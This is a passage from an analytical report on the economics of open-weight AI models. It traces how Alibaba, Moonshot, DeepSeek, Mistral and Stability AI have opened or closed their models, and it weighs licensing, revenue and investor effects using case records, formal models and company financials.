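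Qwen3-Max was not clearly better than an open-weight Alibaba model from two months earlier. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* gives it 142 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and gives the earlier model 143. The one-point difference probably means nothing, but these scores make it hard to argue that Alibaba was keeping a much better model for paying customers in 2025.

In March 2026 several leading members of Alibaba's Qwen team left, including Lin Junyang, the technical lead, and Yu Bowen, who led the later stages of training. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reported that Lin announced the resignation on X early on 4 March. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, approved it the next day and told staff that the company would keep to its open-source strategy. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reported that Alibaba was trying to calculate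 how much its open models were costing it in API sales.

Outsiders linked the departures to a retreat from open models, but the most detailed account, Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, gives more support to other explanations. Managers planned to split the Qwen team by function and merge the parts with other groups, while Lin had wanted the text, image and code teams to work more closely together. At an emergency meeting, staff complained that outside customers could buy computing power from Alibaba more easily than they could get it themselves. The core team had slightly more than 100 people and had published over 400 models since 2023.

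Still, Alibaba's open releases did shrink that spring. Qwen's release log on GitHub lists eight open models in the two weeks before Lin left, the largest with 397 billion weights, and two in the next five months, with 35 and 27 billion. The log covers only the main series, so Alibaba may have published other models. It released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max without weights, and began to charge for its coding tool, Qwen Code. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that Alibaba wanted revenue from its best models more than reach. The Max models had always been closed, but the open models below them had become much smaller.

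Alibaba then released the weights of one of its best models for the first time. It launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, promised the weights for the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*), and released them on 12 August. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only a few weeks earlier. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, had been taking turns at the top of the open-weight rankings while Alibaba kept its best models closed.

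According to the Qwen model card, the downloadable version accepts only text and always writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alibaba's hosted version also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step, has built-in tools, and takes a million tokens of input by default. Anyone who wanted the full version still had to buy it from Alibaba, and large hosts needed a separate licence to sell even the reduced one. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B had no such gaps. It scored 52 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, above the 47 of Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba had been selling as its best model months earlier.

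Qwen4-Max followed in November without weights. Alibaba's announcement didn't mention any plan to release them, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Alibaba did promise the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, which TMTPost expected to come out one after another (*阿里正式发布Qwen4*). The first one mentioned in the press was Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba published on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

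Alibaba has released weights for one of the seven Max models described here, Qwen3.8-Max. With Qwen4-Max, it returned to its usual practice of keeping the weights closed. It could still publish them later, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max nine days after launch. But in August it had announced the release date for the Qwen3.8-Max weights in advance, and as of early December, almost three weeks after Qwen4-Max launched, it had made no similar announcement.

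### Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their best models

Moonshot, founded in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed but later released open ones. According to the newsletter Interconnected, the first model attracted so little interest that the company decided to open the weights of later generations. The release dates are consistent with that account, since Moonshot published several smaller models in early 2025 and its large K2 model that July. Few people in the United States had heard of the company until programmers there began to use its open models.

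Moonshot has since become more commercial without closing its models. It now sells each new flagship through its own services before publishing the weights. K3 was available only from Moonshot from 16 July 2026 until the company published the weights later that month. Moonshot released its successor, K3.1 Pro, in the same order and had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The K3 licence also requires most hosts to make a deal with Moonshot before they sell access.

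A head start of about two weeks is a much milder restriction than keeping a model private, since customers who can wait lose almost nothing. But it makes Moonshot the only seller of a new model during the weeks when it gets the most attention, and the K3 launch drew so many people that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. A developer could lengthen the head start a little with each release and so close its models gradually, with no clear date for the change.

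DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample to the idea that open developers always become more closed over time. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer started and financed it in 2023. DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models since its first releases that November, including V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time on several benchmarks, so DeepSeek could plausibly have charged a lot for it instead of giving it away.

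DeepSeek's licences have also become looser. It first released V3's weights under its own licence, which listed forbidden uses, but put R1 and a March 2025 update of V3 under the permissive MIT licence. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek would not close its models. He argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving field, and that a strong community of engineers and users matters more.

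DeepSeek's main models were still open in December 2026, despite their popularity. In early August, its V4 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, with 7.22 trillion tokens in a week, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's case shows that neither success nor high training costs are enough to make a developer close its models. Other developers may not be able to do the same, though, because DeepSeek had a rich parent to pay its bills while it grew.

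### Mistral and Stability AI try several arrangements

The French company Mistral published Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, a few months after it was founded. By December it was offering a stronger model, Mistral Medium, through its API only. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, also closed, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that sales would pay for expensive research and that the company would keep two product ranges, one open and one commercial.

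Mistral has changed which models it releases openly. In July 2024 it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research only, so businesses had to buy a licence. In January 2025 it said it would move its general-purpose models from such licences back to Apache 2.0, but that May it released Mistral Medium 3 without weights. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, its biggest open model until then with 675 billion weights, under Apache 2.0. Its record in February 2024 alone would suggest an open company that closed, but comparing Large with Large 3 suggests the opposite. Heavybit lists Mistral among the companies retreating from open models because it "has gone into services", but selling services is one way a company can pay for open models.

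Stability AI, a British company, helped start the argument about open image generators when it released Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. Researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway had done much of the work, and Stability had supplied computing power. The model's responsible-use licence allowed businesses to use it.

Stability then tried to charge for its models. In November 2023 it released a faster version, SDXL Turbo, for non-commercial use only, and in December it introduced a paid membership for commercial users of its newer models. Its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024 amid reports that the company was short of money. In April Stability began selling access to Stable Diffusion 3 through an API, and in June it published the weights of a medium-sized version under a non-commercial licence,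 with paid terms for businesses.

Users disliked the results and the terms. Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models, temporarily banned everything based on the new model because it wasn't sure what the licence allowed. In July Stability admitted that the model had fallen short and that the licence had caused confusion. Less than a year after tightening its terms, it partly reversed the change by switching to a licence that is free for anyone earning under $1 million a year. It used the same terms for the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 that October.

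Users could put pressure on Stability because its business depended on people adapting its models and sharing the results, and because users already had older versions they liked. OpenAI faced no similar pressure over GPT-3, since almost nobody outside the company had ever had the weights.

### The seven records together

The table lists the main events for each developer. The last column gives each developer's position in early December 2026, as far as public releases show.

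| Developer | First open release | Shift | Kind of shift | Stated reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, 2018 | GPT-3 by API only, June 2020; gpt-oss, August 2025 | Closed language models for years, then opened weaker ones | Misuse, cost of research, size of the model | Best models closed; gpt-oss public |
| Meta | LLaMA, February 2023, for researchers | Muse Spark closed, April 2026; Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Closed for six months, then partly reopened | Safety of very capable systems (2025); wider access (2026) | Muse Wonder closed; Muse Spark Open public |
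| Alibaba | Qwen-7B, August 2023 | Max models closed from 2024; Qwen3.8-Max opened, August 2026; Qwen4-Max closed, November 2026 | Best models closed, smaller ones open, with one exception | None in the Qwen4-Max announcement | Qwen4-Max closed; Qwen4-35B-A3B public |
| Moonshot | Smaller models, then K2, 2025 | Closed first Kimi model, then open ones; stricter licence from July 2026 | Opened, then added a head start and terms for hosts | Weak response to the closed model, according to Interconnected | K3.1 Pro public |
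| DeepSeek | November 2023 | MIT licence for main models from 2025 | Became more permissive | Secrecy gives only a temporary advantage | Main models public |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large closed, February 2024; Large 3 open, December 2025 | Mixed, in both directions | Sales pay for research | Large 3 public; also sells closed models and services |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Non-commercial terms, 2023–24; looser ones, July 2024 | Stricter licence, partly reversed | Confusion over the stricter terms | Stable Diffusion 3.5 public; larger businesses pay |

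Only OpenAI and Meta temporarily stopped publishing the weights of any new language models. OpenAI resumed after more than five years and Meta after six months, but both kept their strongest models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before a stronger closed model, and Meta released Muse Spark Open three days after a stronger closed model.

Alibaba and Mistral have published some models and held back others, and each has at some point released a model near the top of its range. Stability changed its terms but kept publishing. Moonshot and DeepSeek became more open, though Moonshot has since made its licence more restrictive. Judging by these seven developers, a company under commercial pressure is much more likely to keep its best model closed or charge some users than to stop releasing open weights.

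### Why the famous cases mislead

Like the lists of relicensed software, this list of seven leaves out most of the developers that never changed course. Google has offered its open Gemma models beside its closed Gemini models since early 2024, so it has never had to announce a retreat from open models. The list also omits IBM, NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which published an open video model on the same day that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max. Three of the seven developers now hold back their best model after once publishing it. If the list also included fifteen developers that had never closed anything, the proportion would be three of 22.

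Adding every open developer would create the opposite problem, because it would understate how many eventually stop releasing open models. Many of them are young, and a company that released its first model last year has had little time to run short of money or lose patience. Others have stopped without saying so. When a small laboratory publishes one model and never another, there is no clear date when it stopped, and researchers who count only active projects would miss it.

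Whether a developer counts as open depends on which of its models are counted. If every model counts equally, Alibaba is one of the most open developers in the world, because it has published more than 400 models and closed ones make up a tiny share. If only its best model at each moment counts, Alibaba has been closed for most of the time since 2024. The first measure is more useful to a hospital that needs a small model for its own computers, while the second is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the public can get the most capable AI.

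The press can also inflate the count by reporting the same change more than once. It reported Alibaba's turn away from openness in September 2025, spring 2026 and November 2026. Each time, Alibaba was keeping a Max model private, as it had in April 2024. The only real exception was the reopening in August 2026, which lasted for a single model.

Predictions have also tended to extrapolate from the latest event. In spring 2026, after Muse Spark and the departures from Alibaba, Heavybit assumed that most Chinese developers would close their frontier models over time. Since then Moonshot has published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba has opened one flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, and closed the next, Qwen4-Max. Heavybit gave no date, so its prediction could still come true, and Qwen4-Max is some evidence for it. But the opposite forecast, made in October when Muse Spark Open had just come out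 and Qwen3.8-Max was two months old, would have looked wrong by mid-November.

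## Why do companies give models away, and why do the reasons weaken?

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets other hosts sell the model without paying for its training, so the developer has to gain something worth more than the sales it loses. Companies have several reasons to think they will, most of which depend on circumstances that change. For example, free publicity is worth much more to an unknown company than to a famous one. A company therefore tends to lose its reasons for giving away its best model as it grows, though new companies with the same reasons keep appearing.

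### Selling something else

A complement is a product that sells better when another product gets cheaper. Chips and cloud computing are complements of AI models, because people who download a free model still need a machine to run it on. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter in support of open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that how a company makes money helps to predict its position, since sellers of infrastructure were in favour and laboratories that sell closed models were more sceptical. Google and OpenAI don't fit this pattern neatly, because they sell mostly closed models but signed within days. Anthropic had not signed. Signing a letter requires little of a company, so the models it publishes are better evidence of what it wants.

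A company may also make a product free to stop someone else from controlling it. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this "layer defense". *What comes next with open models*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects (not Interconnected), compares it with Google's decision to give away Android and Chrome. Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo models, quotes a 2011 essay by the investor Bill Gurley, who argued that Google didn't need to profit from either one because they kept other companies from getting between Google and its search users. Gurley also noted that Google kept its search and advertising code private.

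This reason weakens when models become too expensive to give away. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites an estimate that the computing for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $170 million. Meta could afford that in 2024, but Lambert thinks the strategy is hard to keep up now that competing properly costs billions. The reason also weakens when the company starts to sell the model itself. Zuckerberg could say in 2024 that Meta didn't sell access to models, but in 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark through an API, so free copies could have taken paying customers.

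Lambert considers Nvidia the one company with an obvious lasting reason to publish models, because it sells the chips that run them. Even so, Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* lists ways Nvidia could lose interest. Its models might compete too well with its biggest customers' models, or the customers might design their own chips and shrink the profits that pay for Nvidia's models. Nvidia might also decide to keep a very strong model for itself.

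Governments can also want AI to be cheap because it complements goods their countries make. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing in AI and spoke of AI moving into the physical world. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, explains this as an attempt to make AI cheap because China leads in robots and other physical goods that would use it. Thompson suspected that the speech contributed to Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max. If so, the effect was brief, because Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed four months later.

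### Winning users as a latecomer

A new developer struggles to sell a model that is slightly worse than the one customers already use. If it publishes the weights, people can try the model on their own machines without signing a contract or trusting an unknown company with their data. Lambert's *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) gives this as the best explanation of why Chinese laboratories first published their models. They needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from programmers around San Francisco. Lambert, who has visited several of the laboratories, thinks their underlying aim, much like that of OpenAI and Anthropic, is to build the most capable model they can.

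The approach worked for Moonshot. The programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, and the delivery company DoorDash gave some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune (2026).

A company has less reason to give its models away once they succeed. Customers who know a model will pay for it, and they will pay more if it is close to the best closed models. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot launched K3 at $15, much less than the $50 Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 but far more than the $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or the $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. A company that can charge $15 has much more to lose when rivals host its model than one that charges $0.87.

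One participant in the interview study *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought that start-ups were unlikely to publish their models, because big companies have other services to sell but "for small companies, the model itself is all they have". This describes the early years of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral poorly, but it better describes the pressure on a start-up that already has paying customers.

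When a model is easy to adopt, its users can also leave easily. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed every model version sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for capability at release. The median frontier version lost half its share of the site's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so a large company with a long contract would probably move more slowly. The half-life was nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, and there was no decline for translation.

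In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Christopher Foster (2025; not the Foster who counted relicensed software projects) expects openness to last and perhaps expand, because AI companies use it to compete for technological leadership. Openness could last across the industry even if most companies eventually close their best models, since each company that does so gives the next latecomer a chance to compete by being open.

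### Reputation, recruits and investors

Researchers generally like to publish, so a laboratory that lets them can hire people it might otherwise lose. In a 2016 email, Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for OpenAI to share its work. Open releases also impress investors. Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $18 billion in March 2026, four times its valuation three months earlier, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Its sales were also growing, so the open models may not be the main cause of the higher valuation.

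Lost sales grow as more companies use an open model, but the gain in reputation doesn't grow in the same way. A developer gets much of the credit in the first weeks after release, however many companies later use the model.

A stock-market listing also makes a company answer to public shareholders. Private investors may accept years of losses in exchange for influence, but a listed company has to publish its results, and its share price can fall in a day. Zhipu, which makes the Z.ai models, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. From the close of trading on 15 July to the close on 17 July, around the launch of K3, Zhipu's shares fell by 35.1% and MiniMax's by 17.1%, according to Taboga. Shares in Alibaba, which also publishes models but makes most of its money in other ways, fell by 0.7%.

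Lambert expects Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot to have financial trouble in the coming years if they keep giving away their strongest models. But Zhipu and MiniMax, which are both publicly listed, were still publishing open models by the summer. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index just before K3, and MiniMax published its open video model seven months after its listing.

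### Help from outsiders

Once a model is public, other people find ways to run it faster, compress it and adapt it to new uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found a new group of developers who specialise in compressing and adapting other people's models. The original developer can copy any method that makes the model cheaper to run.

Developers also benefit from each other's published research. Lambert points out that part of K3's design closely resembles Gated DeltaNet, a late-2024 technique that university researchers did much to develop. Recent Qwen models use a related design. But a company can read other people's papers without publishing its own weights, so this benefit gives it more reason to want others to be open than to be open itself.

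Outside help has limits because a model is hard to improve in pieces. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, open projects with a single large structure, such as the office program OpenOffice, "never built much of a community". A file of weights seems at least as monolithic. One person interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* said that big companies hardly collaborate on models because they are competitors.

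Rivals can also use a released model to help train their own. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its first model, Inkling, Fortune reported. The developer may lose data on how people use its model as well. Stratechery points out that whoever runs a model collects this data, which helps to improve the next one. When customers use an open model through another host, that host gets the data.

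### Too few chips to serve everyone

Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the K3 launch, when 48 hours of requests had nearly filled its machines, according to TechNode (2026). A developer that is short of capacity loses little when other hosts serve the customers it has to turn away. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks the controls make publishing weights more attractive to these laboratories but don't fully explain why they do it.

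This reason lasts only as long as the shortage. If Moonshot had enough chips, it could serve other hosts' customers itself. A shortage is also not a reason to let others host the model for free. K3's licence requires most hosts to make a deal with Moonshot, and Outlook Business reported that by August 2026 the company was seeking a share of revenue from large American cloud companies.

### An invented example

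This example uses invented numbers to show how the reasons fit together. Suppose a model cost $200 million to train and costs $1 per million tokens to run, whoever runs it. "Earnings" here means sales minus the cost of running the model, before subtracting the training cost.

| | Tokens used per year | Price per million | Tokens the developer serves | Developer's earnings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
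| Closed | 60 trillion | $3.00 | 60 trillion | $120 million |
| Permissive licence | 300 trillion | $1.20 | 60 trillion | $12 million |
| 20% royalty on hosts | 250 trillion | $1.50 | 50 trillion | $85 million |
| Closed, unknown developer | 5 trillion | $3.00 | 5 trillion | $10 million |

With a closed model, the developer clears $2 per million tokens. Under the permissive licence, competition pushes the price down to $1.20, and people use five times as many tokens. The developer serves a fifth of them, the same number as before, but clears only 20 cents per million. Under the royalty licence, it earns $25 million from the tokens it serves itself. Hosts sell the other 200 trillion tokens for $300 million and pay the developer $60 million of that. After running costs, they keep 20 cents per million, the same as under the permissive licence.

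An unknown developer that could sell only 5 trillion tokens with a closed model would earn $10 million, slightly less than it would with the permissive licence. Closing the model becomes better than the permissive licence once closed sales would exceed 6 trillion tokens, but the royalty licence remains better than closing until those sales reach 42.5 trillion. A company that starts with a permissive licence and becomes popular therefore has a reason to change, and its first move may well be to a stricter licence rather than a closed model.

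The developer also has to recover the $200 million, which at these rates would take 20 months with a closed model, about 28 months with royalties and almost 17 years with the permissive licence. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a model version after a median of 16 months. Even a closed model would need growing sales to recover the cost in that time.

A company that also sells a complementary product, such as cloud computing, could still prefer the permissive licence. If every million tokens brought it 45 cents of profit in that other business, the extra 240 trillion tokens would make up for the $108 million it lost on the model.

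Several assumptions could easily fail:

- Hosts might refuse to pay the royalty. If they all moved their customers to another open model, the developer would be left with the $25 million from its own sales.
- A rival might publish a similar model and force the closed price down to $1.50. With the same 60 trillion tokens, the closed developer would earn $30 million, much less than the royalty licence was supposed to bring.
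- The developer might run its model more cheaply than other hosts. At 80 cents per million instead of $1, it would earn $24 million under the permissive licence instead of $12 million.
- The unknown developer's release might fail to attract attention. With a tenth of the assumed use it would earn $1.2 million, and it would have done better to sell to its few customers.

### Two formal models of the choice

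*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how publishing a model today affects which customers its developer keeps later. In its two-period theory, an established developer (the incumbent) sells access to its model, and a customer such as Cursor (the deployer) adapts the model for its own product. In the second period, another developer offers an alternative at a low price.

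The incumbent begins by choosing a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, which stands for everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including access to weights, documentation and tools. To bring its product to quality Q, the deployer has to spend

cQ² / (1 + η),

where c is a constant, so openness makes the work cheaper and encourages the deployer to use the model more. But some of what the incumbent publishes, such as tools and configurations, also makes it cheaper to adapt the rival's model later. The deployer's experience has the opposite effect, because it makes it cheaper to carry on with the incumbent. With k for the strength of this learning, and the rival matching the incumbent's second-period terms, the deployer stays if

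kQ ≥ η,

where Q is the quality it reached in the first period and η is the first period's openness. In other words, what the customer has learned about the incumbent's model has to be worth at least as much as the help that the incumbent's openness gives to the rival.

The incumbent then has three sensible strategies. Xu and colleagues illustrate them with a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas give the following results for three strengths of learning.

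| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent |

When customers learn little that ties them to the model, the incumbent expects to lose them, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When learning ties them more closely, keeping them becomes worthwhile and the incumbent restricts openness. When the tie is stronger still, the incumbent cuts its fee to encourage use, and customers become so attached that it can open up again without losing them. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning ties customers more closely, so a company that closes its models could have good commercial reasons to reopen them later.

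The theory also implies that a law requiring full openness could backfire, because an incumbent that had charged a low fee to keep its customer would no longer have a reason to keep the fee low. That result may not hold if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

Xu and colleagues leave out much of what matters in the invented example. They assume that the two models are about equally capable, that the incumbent pays nothing for training, and that it sets the price of access to its own model, as if no other host could offer it. Their result is about keeping customers when a better-suited model comes along, and it probably underestimates the cost of publishing weights under a permissive licence.

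Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, ask how the choice depends on how good the model is. A developer chooses openness ω between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and another company then improves the model from performance α₀ to α₁. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁.

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the reputation it gains from an open one, and c is the cost of hosting. A more open developer gives up revenue for reputation and saves on hosting, but it must also pay for a careful release (the α₀ω term).

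Qiu and colleagues find that developers generally prefer to close stronger models, even when opening them would bring a good reputation, because a strong model can earn plenty without anyone else improving it. A developer with a weak model may prefer to open it, partly so that another company can make it worth buying. Qiu and colleagues note that Google fits this pattern, since it publishes weaker models alongside its stronger closed ones.

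The result depends partly on the assumption that a stronger model costs more to release. Without that cost, the developer of a very strong model would open it whenever the gain in reputation plus the saving on hosting exceeded its share of the revenue from keeping the model closed. DeepSeek could fit that description. The theory also includes only one developer, so it can't show what happens when a rival publishes a similar model first. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying competition between developers in later work.

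### How investors reacted to open releases

If investors thought open models would destroy AI companies' profits, share prices should fall when a strong open model comes out. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, collected 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and measured how market prices moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Many of these windows overlapped, so Björkegren estimated the effects of all the releases together and measured them against the general trend.

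The clearest results were for 30-year US Treasury bonds. Their yields, roughly the interest rates the government pays to borrow for that long, fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The gap of 27 to 30 basis points is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some tests Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the trend. The gap did not depend on how good the models were, how far they were behind the best one, or whether the open ones were Chinese.

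Higher yields are hard to interpret. They could mean that investors expect faster growth, or that more companies will borrow to build on free models. In the theory that Björkegren's study builds on, they could also mean a higher chance of either abundance or catastrophe. The result depends, too, on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves bonds. Share prices would measure expected profits more directly, but they were too noisy to give a clear answer. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, the difference was slightly positive for Google and Amazon.

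Two releases had more obvious effects. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between 24 and 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek's low reported training costs led investors to doubt how many chips AI would need. They fell only 4.6% around the launch of K3, when Zhipu and MiniMax fell the most. Taboga argues that investors saw K3 as another credible supplier at frontier prices, which is worst for laboratories that sell nothing besides their models. Both releases came during earnings season, and K3 also coincided with a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not attribute the price changes to the releases alone.

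### Do open weights undercut frontier research?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to K3 with a post on X that warned of "full AI communism". He also makes a more serious economic argument. In a passage that Lambert reprints, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Lambert agrees, explaining that a laboratory pays for its next model with profits from its current one and money from investors. A strong free model limits what the laboratory can charge, which reduces its profits. Investors then expect the company to be worth less and invest less in it.

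The laboratories depend heavily on investors. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Customers were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

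Thompson thinks the threat to profits is exaggerated, because free weights remove the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it. Stratechery gives the example of three suppliers of an identical product, who can each make ten units, at $10, $15 and $20 apiece. If customers want 25 units, the price has to reach $20 to bring in the third supplier. The first then earns a profit of $10 on each unit, the second $5, and the third nothing. If AI became a commodity like this, the laboratories with the lowest cost per correct answer would still make money, and Thompson expects those to be OpenAI and Anthropic.

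The price of a token can be a poor guide to that cost. K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about 130 million of them on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median for other models. The tests cost only 29% less with K3 than with Sol, according to Taboga. Thompson also argues that the shortage of computing power keeps prices well above running costs for now. That protects the laboratories only while the shortage lasts, though Thompson expects much greater use to make up for lower prices.

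The record since DeepSeek's R1 mostly supports Thompson. Over the next eighteen months people used many more open-weight models, but closed models kept growing too and demand for AI chips did not fall. The Axios columnist who had wondered in early 2025 whether DeepSeek would be an "extinction-level event" for some venture capital firms conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic had since massively increased their revenues. Zhang and colleagues found that price competition explained almost none of the market share that models lost on OpenRouter, and that customers instead left for newer and better models.

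None of this rules out a smaller effect. OpenAI and Anthropic might have grown even faster without open competitors, and a steady supply of open models near the frontier did not immediately follow R1. If open weights do reduce investment, users could lose something. Under strong assumptions about how customers choose and how companies set prices, Zhang and colleagues calculate that developers already invest less in new models than would be best for the people who benefit from them. Their calculation depends only on market shares, so it leaves out any dangers from faster progress.

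Lambert accepts that open models slow the frontier laboratories and thinks this is good because cheaper models spread through the economy faster, more people have a say in how the technology develops, and everyone gets more time to deal with new dangers. Lambert also doubts that the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming among the world's most valuable companies. Both Ball and Lambert have a stake in the argument, since Ball works for a company that sells closed models and Lambert has spent years building open ones. But they agree that open models slow the frontier laboratories, and disagree mainly about whether that is a loss.

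### Would other companies pay for a shared model?

If model developers can't earn enough from open weights, companies that benefit from them might pay instead, as they did with Linux. *How much will openness matter to AI?* argues that Linux won because operating systems had become a commodity. Google, Facebook and Amazon had nothing to gain from a better private operating system, so they shared the cost of maintaining a common one and competed on search, social networks and cloud services. Taboga similarly argues that the spread of open-source software in the 1990s moved the industry's profits to infrastructure, support and distribution, though companies that sold only the part that became free could lose a lot.

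The argument works best for models that do routine jobs. Thompson thinks AI is close to being a commodity for many useful tasks, such as writing simple business applications, and a company gains little from owning a slightly better model for those tasks. But customers still pay much more for the most capable models, so a company that released one would give away a kind of advantage that nobody had in operating systems.

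Credit for a model is also harder to divide than credit for a program like Linux. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* said that a model's success depends on computing power, data and algorithms in ways that are hard to separate, and that this makes it nearly impossible to agree on who owns the model or how to divide the profits.

The partners would also have to keep paying. Linux code written years ago can still be useful, while a frontier model on OpenRouter loses nearly all its market share in a year. What a developer learns from building a model lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability it carries over to later models loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value each year. If the partners paid for a single training run, their model would soon be outdated, so they would get more for their money by funding a permanent team that kept releasing new ones.

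## How much do developers earn from open weights?

Developers earn nothing when someone downloads a model under a permissive licence, so they sell access through their own APIs and subscriptions, install models privately for large customers, sell cloud computing, and raise money from investors. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private and publish no accounts, though CnTechPost reported that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after the launch of K2.5. Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because their shares trade in Hong Kong, and Alibaba reports some figures for AI. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's and MiniMax's revenue grew very fast but was far less than their research spending.

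### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu, now called Z.AI in English, reports in yuan. The table converts its figures at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax's figures come from its own *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, mainly computing.

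| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Share of revenue from API and related services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |

Gross profit corresponds to the left side of the break-even condition (p − c) × U ≥ F, and research spending corresponds very roughly to the right. Zhipu's gross profit covered about 12% of its research spending and MiniMax's about 7%. Both companies reported smaller losses than a year earlier, mostly because an accounting charge related to their pre-listing shares shrank. Excluding that charge and a few other items, Zhipu's loss grew by 12% and MiniMax's more than doubled.

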